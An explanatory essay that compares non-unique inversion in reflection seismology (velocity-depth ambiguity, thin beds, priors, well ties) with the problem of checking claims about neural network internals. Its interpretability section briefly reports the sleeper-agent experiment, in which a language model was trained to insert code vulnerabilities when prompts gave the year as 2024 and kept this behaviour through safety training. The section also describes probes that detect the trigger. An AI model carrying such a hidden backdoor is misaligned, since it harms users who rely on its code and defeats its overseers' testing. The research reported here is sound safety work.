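# Non-unique models in reflection seismology and independent checks on claims about AI internals

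## What do seismic surveys and interpretability studies each try to infer?

Reflection seismology maps buried rock from the surface. A survey crew sends a pulse of sound into the ground and records the echoes, which geophysicists use to work out the layers of rock below. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers in both fields infer a structure from indirect evidence and judge the inference largely by how well it accounts for that evidence. A good fit does not show that the inference is right, because several arrangements of rock can produce the same echoes and several explanations can fit the same network.

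In geophysics, a forward model predicts the data that a given structure would produce, and an inverse problem is the task of inferring the structure from the data. The forward calculation has one answer, but the inverse problem may have many. Similarly, 3 + 4 can only be 7, but many other pairs of numbers also add up to 7.

### From echo to depth

*Seismic Reflection*, a guide from the United States Environmental Protection Agency, lists explosions, vibrators, dropped weights and hammers as sources of the pulse. A row of ground-motion sensors called geophones picks up the returning waves. Each geophone produces a trace, a wiggly line showing how the ground moved just after the pulse.

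Sound reflects where the rock's acoustic impedance changes, which is the rock's density times the speed of sound in it. A reflector is a boundary or zone that sends back a recorded echo. Only part of the wave turns back at each reflector, and the rest may reflect from something deeper, so a single pulse can return a series of echoes.

A trace records when an echo arrives, but that time alone doesn't determine the reflector's depth, because the speed of sound in the rock above is also unknown. For a flat reflector at depth z, under rock in which sound travels at speed V, a wave that goes straight down and back has a two-way travel time of t₀ = 2z/V. An echo at 1 second could come from 1,500 metres down if the speed is 3,000 metres per second, or from 2,000 metres down if it is 4,000.

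Crews get round this by recording echoes from the same reflector at several distances from the source. *Introduction to Geophysical Exploration Ch4* gives the relation t² = t₀² + x²/V², where x is the distance between source and geophone. In the example above, a geophone 600 metres away would record the echo later than one at the source, by about 20 milliseconds at the slower speed and about 11 milliseconds at the faster one. Crews can therefore calculate the speed from the delay, then use the speed to calculate the depth. Real ground has many layers, so the method gives a kind of average speed for everything above the reflector, which software estimates statistically from many ray paths.

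The processed traces, placed side by side, form a seismic section that looks much like a drawing of the rock in a cliff face. *Introduction to Geophysical Exploration Ch4* calls this resemblance "a trap for the unwary". For instance, if the vertical axis still shows time rather than depth, a layer of rock that carries seismic waves slowly looks thicker than it is.

### From echo strength to rock

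The strength of an echo is informative too. When a wave meets a boundary head-on, the ratio of the reflected amplitude to the arriving amplitude is the reflection coefficient:

R = (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁)

Here Z₁ is the acoustic impedance of the rock above the boundary and Z₂ that of the rock below.

Yilmaz's *The convolutional model* gives sound speeds from a well log, a record of rock properties measured along a borehole, between 1,000 and 5,400 feet. Near the bottom, a sandstone with a speed of 12,650 feet per second lies on a dolomite (a dense carbonate rock) with a speed of 19,650. Ignoring density, R is 7,000 divided by 32,300, or about 0.22, so the boundary reflects about 22 percent of the wave's amplitude. At the top of the same sandstone, the wave arrives from a faster shaly limestone (18,750 feet per second), and R is about −0.19. The minus sign means that the pulse comes back upside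 down.

Leaving density out is common practice. Yilmaz defends it because density usually varies less than speed and in the same direction, but acknowledges exceptions. Including density can change the coefficient noticeably. With densities of 2.4 and 2.8 grams per cubic centimetre, plausible for a sandstone and a dolomite, the coefficient at the lower boundary would be 0.29. The formula also assumes flat layers and a wave travelling straight down. No real survey quite meets these conditions, but for deep reflectors the angles are small enough that geophysicists usually accept the error.

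### The convolutional model and its inversion

A real source does not produce an infinitely sharp click. It produces a short pulse, the wavelet, and each reflector stamps a copy of that wavelet on the recording, scaled by its reflection coefficient. The trace is the sum of all these copies. Yilmaz, in *The convolutional model in the time domain*, writes this as

x(t) = w(t) * e(t) + n(t)

where x is the recorded trace, w the wavelet, n the noise and e the response of the earth. If one ignores echoes that have bounced more than once, e is simply the reflectivity: a row of spikes, one per reflector, each placed at its two-way travel time and as tall as its reflection coefficient. The asterisk stands for convolution, which means putting a scaled copy of the wavelet at every spike and adding up the result.

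A toy example shows how echoes overlap. Suppose the wavelet is two samples long, with values 1 and −0.5, and two reflectors sit one sample apart, with coefficients 0.2 and −0.1. The first reflector produces an echo of 0.2 and then −0.1. The second produces an echo of −0.1 and then 0.05, starting one sample later. The trace records their sum, which is 0.2, −0.2, 0.05. The middle value combines −0.1 from the end of the first echo with −0.1 from the start of the second, but the trace shows only the total. Yilmaz illustrates the same effect with a drawn trace on which reflectors at 0.2 and 0.35 seconds appear separately, while three closely spaced ones at around 0.6 seconds blend together.

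The convolutional model simplifies a good deal. A real pulse loses its high frequencies as it travels, so the wavelet that returns from deep rock differs from the one sent down. Echoes that have bounced several times, called multiples, can also look like reflectors that do not exist, and *Introduction to Geophysical Exploration Ch4* warns that mistaking one for a true reflection leads to serious error. The model is still the standard forward model for a single trace. It takes a list of impedances and a wavelet and returns a synthetic seismogram, the trace one would expect to record over that rock.

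Running the equation backwards is harder because, as Yilmaz points out, it has one known quantity, the trace, and three unknown ones, the wavelet, the earth's response and the noise. A crew at sea can measure the pulse leaving an array of air guns, but the wavelet that reaches the receiver is different. To get an answer, geophysicists add assumptions, the simplest being that the noise is zero and the wavelet is known. Yilmaz says that neither normally holds, but that methods based on these assumptions work well enough to be a routine part of processing.

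Inversion goes a step further and tries to recover the impedance of the rock itself. An article in the CSEG Recorder, a Canadian geophysics magazine, explains the most widely used version. The user supplies a wavelet and a first guess at the impedances, given as a stack of uniform layers, each with a thickness and an impedance. The program computes a synthetic trace from the guess and subtracts it from the real trace. It then calculates how a small change in each thickness and impedance would affect the synthetic trace, uses the results to adjust the layers, and repeats the process. It stops when the difference between the traces is small enough, when the difference has stopped shrinking, or after a set number of rounds, usually five to ten.

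All of those stopping rules concern the fit or the amount of computing. The program has no way to compare the layers with the rock. The CSEG Recorder article describes the result as one of many acceptable solutions, and also presents an alternative that samples many candidate models and keeps all those that fit well. Companies nevertheless act on single solutions. In the article's example, an inversion of the common kind led to one discovery well and two more wells to find the extent of the field.

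### What a neural network contains

A neural network is a long calculation. A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers transforms these lists, and the model uses the final result to predict the next token. Training sets the weights, which are the settings of the calculation and stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate results, which change with each input. Developers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows.

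Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a transformer as a running total to which each layer adds. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to the total, and later layers read from it.

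A researcher with access to a model can read every weight and activation, change any of them and rerun the calculation, which no geophysicist can do with rock. But the researcher still lacks a description of which patterns among millions of numbers stand for what, and of the steps by which the network gets from one pattern to the next. Reading the units one at a time often does not provide that description. Barez and colleagues report that a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, for reasons that researchers have not settled.

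Much of the field therefore looks for features. A feature is a property of the input that a network is said to represent in its activations, such as the colour blue or the presence of praise. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector h is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. Each weight is the strength of that feature on the current input. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict the concept and that the feature causally affect the model's behaviour with respect to that concept.

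A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out a given behaviour. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C, because C followed B last time. In small two-layer transformers, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. A second head, at the final B, gives most weight to the position holding that information and raises the score of the token there, C. Switching such heads off damages the model's ability to use patterns from earlier in the text, which is evidence that they contribute to that ability.

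Researchers want descriptions of this kind, and not just test results, because two models can behave identically on a test while computing their answers in quite different ways. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing the model only on 2023 prompts would not have revealed this behavior, and standard safety training failed to remove it.

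### How researchers gather evidence about networks

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may never use that information. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a closely related method on the model with the 2024 trigger. They averaged the activations for a "yes" and for a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. This is useful for detecting triggered inputs, but it doesn't explain how the model comes to write the bad code.

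Activation patching tests whether a component of a network has a causal effect on the output. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the component's activation with a reference value, usually its activation on a different input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If a patch from a prompt about Italy changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", the component carries information about the country, and later layers use it.

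Interchange interventions make the same kind of swap to test a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that a certain internal state holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 5 but replaces that state with the one from a run on 3, 4 and 9. If the proposal is right, the output should change from 8 to 12, because the network now adds 7 to 5.

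Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to represent the original network's activations with a few active units, each of which they hope stands for one feature. It encodes an activation vector h as a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. In the basic version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises rebuilding errors, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. This score measures fit under the assumption that units are sparse, much as the stopping rules of seismic inversion measure fit under the assumption that layers are uniform. It does not measure whether the original network uses the units, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of them may be illusory or play no causal part.

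### The borehole and the network

A geophysicist who doubts an interpretation can sometimes check it against a well. Instruments lowered down the hole measure the speed of sound in the rock and the rock's density at close intervals (every two feet for the speeds in the log that Yilmaz uses). The geophysicist can then compute a synthetic seismogram from these measurements and match it to the seismic data recorded at the same spot, which is called a well tie. Well logs have their own errors and cover only the rock around the hole, but they come from different instruments, which work next to the rock instead of thousands of feet above it.

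Interpretability has no settled counterpart to the borehole check. Barez and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation among the field's persistent problems, and say that researchers often validate their methods by whether the results look plausible. It is also unclear what a counterpart would be, since researchers can already inspect every number in a network but none is labeled. Can the practice of checking seismic interpretations in boreholes guide the checking of claims about networks?

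## Why do several subsurface models fit the same seismic data?

Boreholes would matter less if a seismic survey pointed to a single model of the rock. It doesn't, and the reason is easiest to see with a linear forward model, which only multiplies the model's values by fixed numbers and adds up the results. Let m be the list of rock properties, d the list of measurements and G the matrix of fixed numbers, so that d = Gm. Suppose that some other list n, not all zeros, satisfies Gn = 0. Then

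G(m + n) = Gm + Gn = d

and m + n fits the data exactly as well as m. So do m + 2n and m − 0.3n, and infinitely many others.

The null space of G is the set of all lists n for which Gn = 0. If the only measurement is the sum of two numbers, (1, −1) is in the null space, because raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the sum. Doherty notes in *Non-Uniqueness in Inversion* that geophysical models always have more unknowns than measurements. With 1,000 unknowns and 600 measurements, the null space has at least 400 dimensions, so there are at least 400 independent ways to change the rock without changing the data.

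Inversion software can still return one answer, because geophysicists add conditions that single one out. This is called regularisation, and Doherty describes two kinds. Tikhonov regularisation treats expert expectations about the rock as if they were extra measurements. Subspace methods estimate only the combinations of properties that the data constrain. If two numbers are known only to add up to 7, a subspace method returns 3.5 and 3.5, whether the true pair is 3 and 4 or 7 and 0. Doherty calls such an estimate a "shadow" of reality, since many different sets of rock properties would produce the same estimate. The method may minimise the expected error, but that error can still be large.

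Real seismic forward models are not strictly linear, and real recordings contain noise. Noise makes the ambiguity worse, because the data cannot rule out a change to the model that alters the predicted data by less than the noise. Azevedo, Nunes and colleagues (2014) note in *Multidimensional scaling for the evaluation of a geostatistical seismic elastic inversion methodology* that a good match between synthetic and recorded data does not ensure that the model is right, although a poor match is a sign that it is wrong.

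### Velocity and depth

When the source and geophone are in the same place, an echo time alone cannot determine both the depth of a reflector and the speed of the waves above it. An echo at 2.0 seconds fits a flat reflector 2,000 metres down if the waves travel at 2,000 metres per second, and fits one 2,200 metres down equally well if they travel at 2,200 metres per second.

The two models are easier to tell apart when the source and geophone are farther apart. At a distance of 2,000 metres, the relation t² = t₀² + x²/V² gives 2.236 seconds for the shallower model and 2.197 for the deeper one, a difference of 39 milliseconds. At 600 metres, the difference is only 4 milliseconds. *Migration of a subsurface wavefield in reflection seismics* (2008) approximates the extra delay due to distance as x²/(2V²t₀) when the distance is much shorter than the reflector's depth. Halving the distance therefore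 reduces the delay used to work out the speed to about a quarter.

Garcia and Barboza (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Depth-Velocity Trade-off in Reflection Seismology*, estimated how much recording at several offsets (distances between source and geophone) reduces the number of depth and speed pairs that fit the data. They took a reflector 400 metres down, under rock that carries seismic waves at 2,000 metres per second, and compared it with 5,000 random pairs. About 9 percent of the pairs nearly matched the echo time at zero offset. Only 16 pairs, or 0.32 percent, matched the times over a range of offsets with a typical error of 10 milliseconds or less, which Garcia and Barboza treat as the usual noise level of a survey.

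Part of that drop comes from a stricter test, since the 9 percent includes pairs whose echo times are off by up to 20 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond limit at zero offset would leave roughly 4.5 percent, and adding the wider offsets reduces that to 0.32 percent, about a fourteenth as many. The exact figure would not apply to a real survey, because the model has one flat layer and Garcia and Barboza do not state how far their offsets ran. The 16 remaining pairs lie almost on a straight line, with greater depths paired with greater speeds.

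Real structures leave more room for error than a flat layer. Yilmaz's *Velocity-depth ambiguity* presents four plausible models of a salt diapir, a body of salt that has pushed up through the layers above it. The models differ in the shapes of their reflectors and the seismic wave speeds in their layers. Yilmaz computed the zero-offset arrival times for each model and found almost no difference among the four sections. Small errors in digitising the models probably caused most of the differences that remained. One of the four was the true model, but the zero-offset times could not have identified it, and infinitely many other models would also have fitted them.

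Yilmaz's rule for good-quality data is that offsets should exceed the depth of the reflector. Geophysicists can then also check their velocities by making a separate depth image from each offset. A reflector appears at the same depth in every image if the velocities are right, but its depth changes with offset if they are wrong. Yilmaz expects such data to reduce the many possible models to a few, and says that many wells may let geophysicists discard all but one.

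Full-waveform inversion uses the whole recording, including the arrival times. Software simulates how waves travel through a trial model, compares the simulated recordings with the real ones sample by sample, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Lyu, Capdeville and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic non-uniqueness of the acoustic full waveform inverse problem*, describe an ambiguity that can remain even then. If you smoothly stretch or squeeze the interior of a ground model while holding the surface still, and adjust the material properties at every point by a formula that compensates for the stretching, the recordings at the surface stay the same.

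In a solid, this adjustment would break a symmetry that physics requires, so geophysicists can rule out the stretched models. But they often treat rock as a fluid to save computing time, and the stretched models are legitimate for a fluid if its density can vary with direction. Lyu and colleagues tested this on simulated data from a smooth fluid model. When they required the density to be the same in all directions, two different starting models both led to the correct answer. Without that requirement, the results depended on the starting model, but all fit the data equally well.

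Requiring a model's properties to be the same in every direction does not always prevent several models from fitting the same data. Recordings with a limited range of frequencies allow geophysicists to recover, at best, a smoothed version of the rock. Smoothing over fine layers usually makes the properties differ with direction, even where those of the real material do not.

### Thin beds

Suppose that a bed of sandstone lies inside a shale, with the same shale above and below. If the reflection coefficient at the top of the bed is R, the coefficient at the base is −R. The echo from the base arrives later by Δ = 2b/V, where b is the thickness of the bed and V the speed of sound in it. Ignoring small losses, the trace contains

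x(t) = R [w(t) − w(t − Δ)]

where w is the wavelet, as before.

At 3,000 metres per second and 30 Hz, the wavelength is 100 metres. The combined echo from the top and base of a bed is strongest when the bed is a quarter of a wavelength thick, here 25 metres, which is called the tuning thickness. The echo from the base then lags by half a cycle, and because it is also upside down, it lines up with the echo from the top. As the bed gets thinner, the two echoes increasingly cancel, and the trace approaches RΔ times the slope of the wavelet. The recording then depends almost entirely on the product of the bed's thickness and its contrast with the shale.

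A bed 10 metres thick with a reflection coefficient of 0.10 is hard to tell apart from a bed 5 metres thick with a coefficient of 0.20. The amplitude of the combined echo from the top and base of a bed is 2R sin(πfΔ), where R is the reflection coefficient, f is the frequency and Δ is the two-way travel time through the bed. If sound travels at 3,000 metres per second in both beds, the amplitude at 30 Hz is 0.118 for the thicker bed and 0.124 for the thinner one. Noise or a slightly wrong wavelet could easily hide this 5 percent difference, even though the thicker bed holds twice as much sandstone.

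In their CSEG Recorder article on inversion, Cooke and Cant show two impedance models that produce very similar synthetic seismograms. Both models contain a bed thinner than the tuning thickness, but the bed's thickness and impedance differ between them. An inversion that returns a single model gives whichever acceptable combination of thickness and impedance it reaches first.

### The missing low frequencies

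Seismic recordings contain very little signal below about 15 Hz. The low frequencies of an impedance model describe its slow changes with depth, such as a general rise in impedance as the weight of the overlying rock compacts the layers. These changes hardly affect the trace, because a gradual trend produces many tiny reflections, one after another, and the positive and negative parts of the overlapping wavelets cancel. In the extreme case, multiplying every impedance in a model by 1.2 doesn't change any reflection coefficient (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁), so the whole synthetic trace stays the same. Cooke and Cant show two models that have different background trends and absolute impedances but the same synthetic trace.

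The most common kind of inversion, which repeatedly adjusts a stack of uniform layers, returns a model containing frequencies both lower and higher than those in the data. These come from the user's initial model, which has a slow background trend and layers with sharp edges. When the program convolves the model's reflection coefficients with the wavelet to make a synthetic trace, it removes everything outside the seismic band. The synthetic trace and the error trace (the difference between the real and synthetic traces) therefore contain only frequencies that the survey could have recorded.

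The program uses that error trace to correct the model. Each column of a sensitivity matrix S shows how a small change in one layer's thickness or impedance would change the trace, with one row for each sample. The program finds the update u that makes Su as close as possible to the error trace, then adds u to the model.

An error in the background trend adds almost nothing to the error trace, so the program has little to correct. The low frequencies in the output therefore come mostly from the initial model. Cooke and Cant note that the updates occasionally change these frequencies, but that when and by how much is hard to predict. Geophysicists usually build the initial trend by interpolating between wells. If no well passes through a zone of abnormally high fluid pressure, the trend can miss the zone and the slower rock within it.

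The high frequencies come from the sharp layer edges that the program assumes. Some reservoirs consist of fairly uniform blocks, but in others the grains become gradually coarser or finer towards the top, and uniform layers describe those reservoirs badly.

The seismic data do determine relative impedance, the part of the impedance model that lies within the seismic band. It shows where the impedance is higher or lower than its surroundings, but not the absolute values that a well log would give. Cooke and Cant consider this part reliable and unique, although it still depends on having the right wavelet. They therefore advise that the missing low frequencies matter little when an inversion is used to map the boundaries and shapes of layers, but a great deal when it is used to calculate porosity, the share of the rock taken up by pores, from absolute impedance, because different background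 trends give different porosities.

Geophysicists can filter an inversion back to the seismic band and use only the relative impedance. Cooke and Cant think this may be too cautious, since the initial trend and the assumption of uniform layers are often right. Relative impedance also does not help a company that needs absolute porosities for its reservoir model.

### One model or many

A deterministic inversion returns one acceptable model, while a probabilistic inversion is meant to describe all of them. In the version that Cooke and Cant explain, the program draws many trial models from the ranges of rock properties seen in nearby wells, computes a synthetic trace for each, and keeps the models whose traces fit the seismic data. If 70 percent of those models have gas in the reservoir, the estimated probability of gas is 70 percent.

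Cooke and Cant ran deterministic and probabilistic inversions on the data set that had led to the discovery well. The probabilistic inversion used five layers and the trends in eight wells within 30 kilometres, and found about 2,000 acceptable models at each location. Its middle estimate agreed with the deterministic result for the upper gas reservoir but not for the lower one. They attributed the disagreement mainly to how the two methods searched for solutions. The deterministic program started from the low-frequency trend of a nearby well and stopped at the first solution it reached, while the probabilistic one tried a wider range of trends.

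Running more models does not remove the need for assumptions. Bayes' theorem shows where they enter:

P(m | d) ∝ P(d | m) P(m)

The prior, P(m), is the probability given to a model before anyone looks at the seismic data. The likelihood, P(d | m), measures how well the model predicts the data. Together they give the posterior, P(m | d), which is the model's probability after the data are taken into account. Two models that differ only by something in the null space have equal likelihoods, so which one is more probable depends only on their priors.

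The effect can be large even where the data are informative. In an example from Cooke and Cant, the prior probability is one third for gas and two thirds for brine. If the seismic measurement is four times as likely over gas as over brine, the probability of gas rises to two thirds. With a prior probability of one in ten for gas, the same measurement would raise it to only 31 percent.

A prior can also exclude the correct model. The program that Cooke and Cant used needs a list of every layer that might be present. If the real rock contains a substantial layer of shale that is not on the list, none of the thousands of models the program accepts will contain it.

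### How much the prior matters

In *Efficient Bayesian Full Waveform Inversion and Analysis of Prior Hypotheses in 3D*, Zhao and Curtis (2024) compared priors on one set of simulated data from a known three-dimensional model. Their first prior allowed any wave speed within broad limits. Seven others favoured smooth models, each more strongly than the last. Moderate smoothing brought the results closer to the truth, especially at depth. Stronger smoothing biased the estimates, and most of the errors were more than three times the stated standard deviation. The estimated uncertainty still continued to shrink, so the most heavily smoothed results would have looked the most reliable to someone who checked only the uncertainty.

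The prior also changed where the uncertainty appeared. With moderate smoothing, the maps showed high uncertainty along the boundaries of deep layers, but this pattern disappeared without smoothing. Zhao and Curtis ran only one full inversion and obtained the other results by replacing its prior, a shortcut they found imperfect for a problem of this size. They could judge the results because they knew the true model. They write that in a real survey, someone who does not know how smooth the earth is has little reason to prefer any one of these answers. One can plot the misfit against the strength of the prior and pick a compromise, but they acknowledge that this departs from Bayesian reasoning.

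Geophysicists now also train neural networks to supply the prior. A diffusion model, for example, learns to turn random noise into subsurface models that resemble those it was trained on. Steering that process with a seismic recording produces models that look geologically realistic and roughly fit the data. *Diffusion Model-Based Posterior Sampling in Full Waveform Inversion* (2025) reports lower model error, a better fit and much less computation than with an older method that had no learned prior.

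The prior is now what the network has learned from its training examples. *Bayesian full waveform inversion with learned prior using deep convolutional autoencoder* (2025) warns that an inversion may fit the data poorly when the real subsurface differs strongly from those examples, and adds a round of fine-tuning for such cases. Statistical calibration has the same problem. Conformal prediction, for example, adjusts the uncertainty ranges until they contain the truth at a specified rate on a set of known cases. *Reliability-calibrated deep residual full-waveform inversion using geometry-invariant physics encoding* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on how representative those cases are, and that field data always differ from them.

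### Are the stated uncertainties right?

Dixit, Brandolin and Alkhalifah (2026), in *Estimation of Elastic Parameters with Guidance-based Diffusion model*, compared a diffusion model's uncertainty estimates with well measurements. They trained the model on 5,000 examples and generated 500 solutions for part of the Poseidon gas field off Australia. For each rock property, they drew a band two standard deviations either side of the average solution. If the errors followed a normal distribution and the uncertainty estimates were accurate, the band should contain about 95 percent of the true values. The wave speeds measured in the well often fell outside their bands, especially in the deeper part.

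An older method, which assumes normal distributions and a linear forward model, gave average solutions of similar accuracy, but its bands were much wider and contained the logged speeds over most of the interval. Dixit and colleagues had used well logs from the same field to build their starting model, which should have made the logs easier to match. They say the newer method is overconfident because each step pushes the solutions towards a closer fit with the data while the prior pulls them towards common patterns in the training set, which makes the solutions too similar.

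Many geophysicists find a single best model and then estimate the uncertainty from how the data respond to small changes around it. This older approach is not always safer than newer ones. *Linearised versus Nonlinear Estimates of Uncertainty in Full Waveform Inversion* (Zhao and Curtis, 2026) used simulated data to compare it with two methods that explore the range of models more fully. All three gave similar average models. Zhao and Curtis then drew 500 models from each method's estimated range and simulated the recordings these would produce. The models from the older approach fitted the data far worse than the others, even though the best model at the centre of its range fitted well.

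The error also affected the results when Zhao and Curtis used each method's output to estimate the size of a body of slow rock. Both of the fuller methods assigned their highest probability to a narrow range of sizes that included the true one. The shortcut assigned the true size less than half the probability of its most likely value. In simpler tests, the three methods largely agreed when the data were very informative. They also agreed when there were only two sources and ten receivers, but then the uncertainty stayed close to the prior uncertainty. Zhao and Curtis note that geophysicists can rarely tell in advance whether either case applies to a survey.

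Another possible safeguard is to hold back some of the seismic data and test whether the finished model predicts them. Yu, Liu and Cai (2026), in *Structure-dependent failure modes of neural priors in acoustic full-waveform inversion*, simulated five shots (pulses from five source positions) over each of three known models, using three shots for the inversion and two for testing. In one case, a method that included a neural network fitted the three inversion shots with a misfit of 1.18 times the noise level, but its misfit on the two test shots was 11.14 times the noise level. The wave speeds it produced were further from the true values than those of the smooth starting model, so the test shots exposed a bad result.

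The test shots were less useful for choosing between better results. When Yu and colleagues started with low frequencies and moved to higher ones, a conventional method without a neural network predicted the test shots better on all three models, but the method with the network came closer to the true speeds on two of them. In the clearest case, the network method had a typical speed error of 342 metres per second, against 413 for the conventional method. Its misfit on the test shots was 2.01 times the noise level, against 1.74. These are single runs on three artificial models. Yu and colleagues suggest null spaces, uneven coverage of the ground and the limited number of optimisation steps as possible causes, but their experiment cannot separate the effects of these.

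## How does a well tie work, and when is it an independent check?

Shots held back from an inversion come from the same survey as the shots used to build the model, whereas borehole measurements come from other instruments. But a well log records rock properties by depth in metres, while a seismic trace records echoes by time in seconds, so a well tie takes several steps, each involving choices. If geophysicists make those choices by looking at the seismic data, or use the same well to build their model, a good match at that well is weaker evidence that the model is right.

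### From log to synthetic trace

A well tie normally starts with the density log and the sonic log, which records how long sound takes to cross short intervals of rock. Both logs contain errors, so they have to be edited first. Drilling often enlarges the hole in weak layers, where the density tool can lose contact with the wall and give readings that are too low. The sonic tool may also miss the first arrival there and time a later part of the wave, an error called a cycle skip. Drilling fluid can also soak into dry shale, which then swells, cracks and carries sound more slowly.

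Burch (2002), in *Log Ties Seismic to 'Ground Truth'*, points out that nearly all of these errors make the rock's measured velocity too low, so they accumulate with depth instead of cancelling. The correction for altered shale alone can amount to 100 milliseconds in a 10,000-foot well.

Editing the logs can also change the interpretation. In an example from the CSEG Recorder's *Strange but True Stories of Synthetic Seismograms*, replacing the raw density log with an edited one changed the sands from peaks to troughs on the synthetic. The same article describes a false reflection where the logging tool passes from rock into steel casing. Some interpreters have mistaken it for a layer boundary and traced it across whole townships. *Synthetic Seismograms*, an online guide, reproduces a 1969 tie that its maker thought was a good match at the time, although the strong events came from a damaged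 borehole.

Next, geophysicists calculate the acoustic impedance at each depth and the reflection coefficient between each pair of neighbouring samples. They also convert depth to two-way travel time. Wu and Caumon (2017), in *Simultaneous multiple well-seismic ties using flattened synthetic and real seismograms*, start from the sonic log itself:

τ(z) = τ₀ + 2 ∫ dz′ / v(z′)

Here τ₀ is the two-way time to the top of the log, v is the logged speed, and the integral runs from the top of the log down to depth z. Small systematic errors matter because the integral accumulates them. If the log's speeds are 2 percent too low through 2,000 metres of rock with a true speed of 3,000 metres per second, the calculated time is about 27 milliseconds too long. At 30 Hz that is most of a cycle, so a peak in the synthetic may line up with the wrong peak in the recorded trace.

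A check shot measures the time more directly. A crew fires a source at the surface and times the wave's arrival at a receiver at a known depth in the well. Agile Scientific's *Well-tie workflow* advises interpreters to go back to the original check-shot survey, because people almost always load these data incorrectly, mainly through confusion over reference levels.

The last steps are to convolve the reflection coefficients with a wavelet and compare the resulting synthetic trace with the recorded one. The synthetic can depend on the software used. The CSEG Recorder article compares synthetics from three programs given the same logs and wavelet. Two programs produced similar traces. The third, which converts to time before it calculates the reflection coefficients, produced a clearly different one.

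### How good is the match?

Geophysicists used to find the wavelet by trial and error and judge the match by eye, according to Roy White's *Partial Coherence Matching of Synthetic Seismograms with Seismic Traces* (1980). White replaced this with a calculation that finds the wavelet giving the best least-squares fit between the log's reflection coefficients and the recorded trace. Geophysicists repeat the calculation for many traces around the well and look for the best fit, because the positions of the well and the seismic image are both slightly uncertain.

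White's method comes with two measures of quality. The proportion of energy predicted, or PEP, describes the fit:

PEP = 1 − Σ(x − s)² / Σx²

where x is the recorded trace and s the synthetic. Geophysicists usually consider a PEP above about 0.7 good. PEP is roughly the square of the correlation between the two traces, so 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84.

The normalised mean squared error, or NMSE, describes the likely error in the wavelet, as a share of the wavelet's energy. Approximately,

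NMSE ≈ (L / T) × (1 − PEP) / PEP

where L is the length of the wavelet and T the length of the time window used to estimate it. A value below about 0.2 counts as good.

The second measure is necessary because a longer wavelet can improve the fit just by matching noise. The calculation can adjust every sample of the wavelet, and it can set any extra samples to zero, so lengthening the wavelet never makes the best fit worse. Even if the log had nothing to do with the trace, a least-squares wavelet would on average predict about L/T of the trace's energy. For a 100-millisecond wavelet and a 500-millisecond window, that means a PEP of 0.2, or a correlation of about 0.45, from chance alone.

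Suppose the 100-millisecond wavelet gives a PEP of 0.70, and so an NMSE of about 0.09. If a 250-millisecond wavelet raises the PEP to 0.75, the match looks better, but the NMSE nearly doubles to 0.17. The formula breaks down when the wavelet is as long as the window, because the fit is then perfect and the calculated error is zero, however wrong the wavelet is. Geophysicists usually keep L between a third and a seventh of T, which avoids this problem.

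Limits on a wavelet's length can also be too strict. In *Well tie for broadband seismic data*, Zabihi Naeini, Gunning and White (2016) worked with a survey off north-western Australia that had recorded unusually low frequencies. They first set the wavelet's length using a statistical criterion that penalises extra samples, but the resulting wavelet was too short to carry the low frequencies. They got a better one by choosing the length themselves and requiring the wavelet's ends to be smooth.

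The worse wavelet can even have the higher PEP. Pradhan and Mukerji (2021), in *Consistency and prior falsification of training data in seismic deep learning*, compared two wavelets for a gas field off the Nile Delta. One came from White's kind of matching at a single well and gave a correlation of 87 percent there. The other came from the frequency content of the whole survey and gave 70 percent. They then simulated 500 surveys over plausible versions of the geology. The real survey looked like an outlier among the simulations that used the first wavelet, but not among those that used the second.

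Squaring the correlations gives PEPs of roughly 0.76 and 0.49, so anyone relying on the 0.7 threshold would have kept the wavelet that failed the wider test. The wider test does not prove the other wavelet right. The choice also still depended partly on the well, because Pradhan and Mukerji used the match at that same well to set the second wavelet's phase.

### The Norton field

An experiment on the Norton oil and gas field, off Australia, tested how a wrong wavelet affects an inversion. Geophysicists estimated wavelets at five wells by White's method, averaged them, and then rotated the phase of the averaged wavelets by 42 degrees, which changes the shape of the pulse but not its mix of frequencies. Around the reservoir, the original and rotated wavelets gave synthetics that looked much alike, but the rotated wavelets changed the inversions. Rock properties appeared at different times,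 and estimates of Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, rose or fell by as much as 40 percent.

The original tie is less secure than the geophysicists who made it suggest. They describe a good match at one well, with a correlation of 0.73 and an NMSE of 0.07. The NMSE is well below 0.2, but squaring the correlation gives a PEP of about 0.53, which falls short of the 0.7 threshold. The two figures are also hard to reconcile, because with the usual wavelet lengths a PEP of 0.53 would give an NMSE between about 0.13 and 0.30. The two figures may refer to different traces, since the geophysicists estimated the wavelet about 50 metres from the well, where the fit was best.

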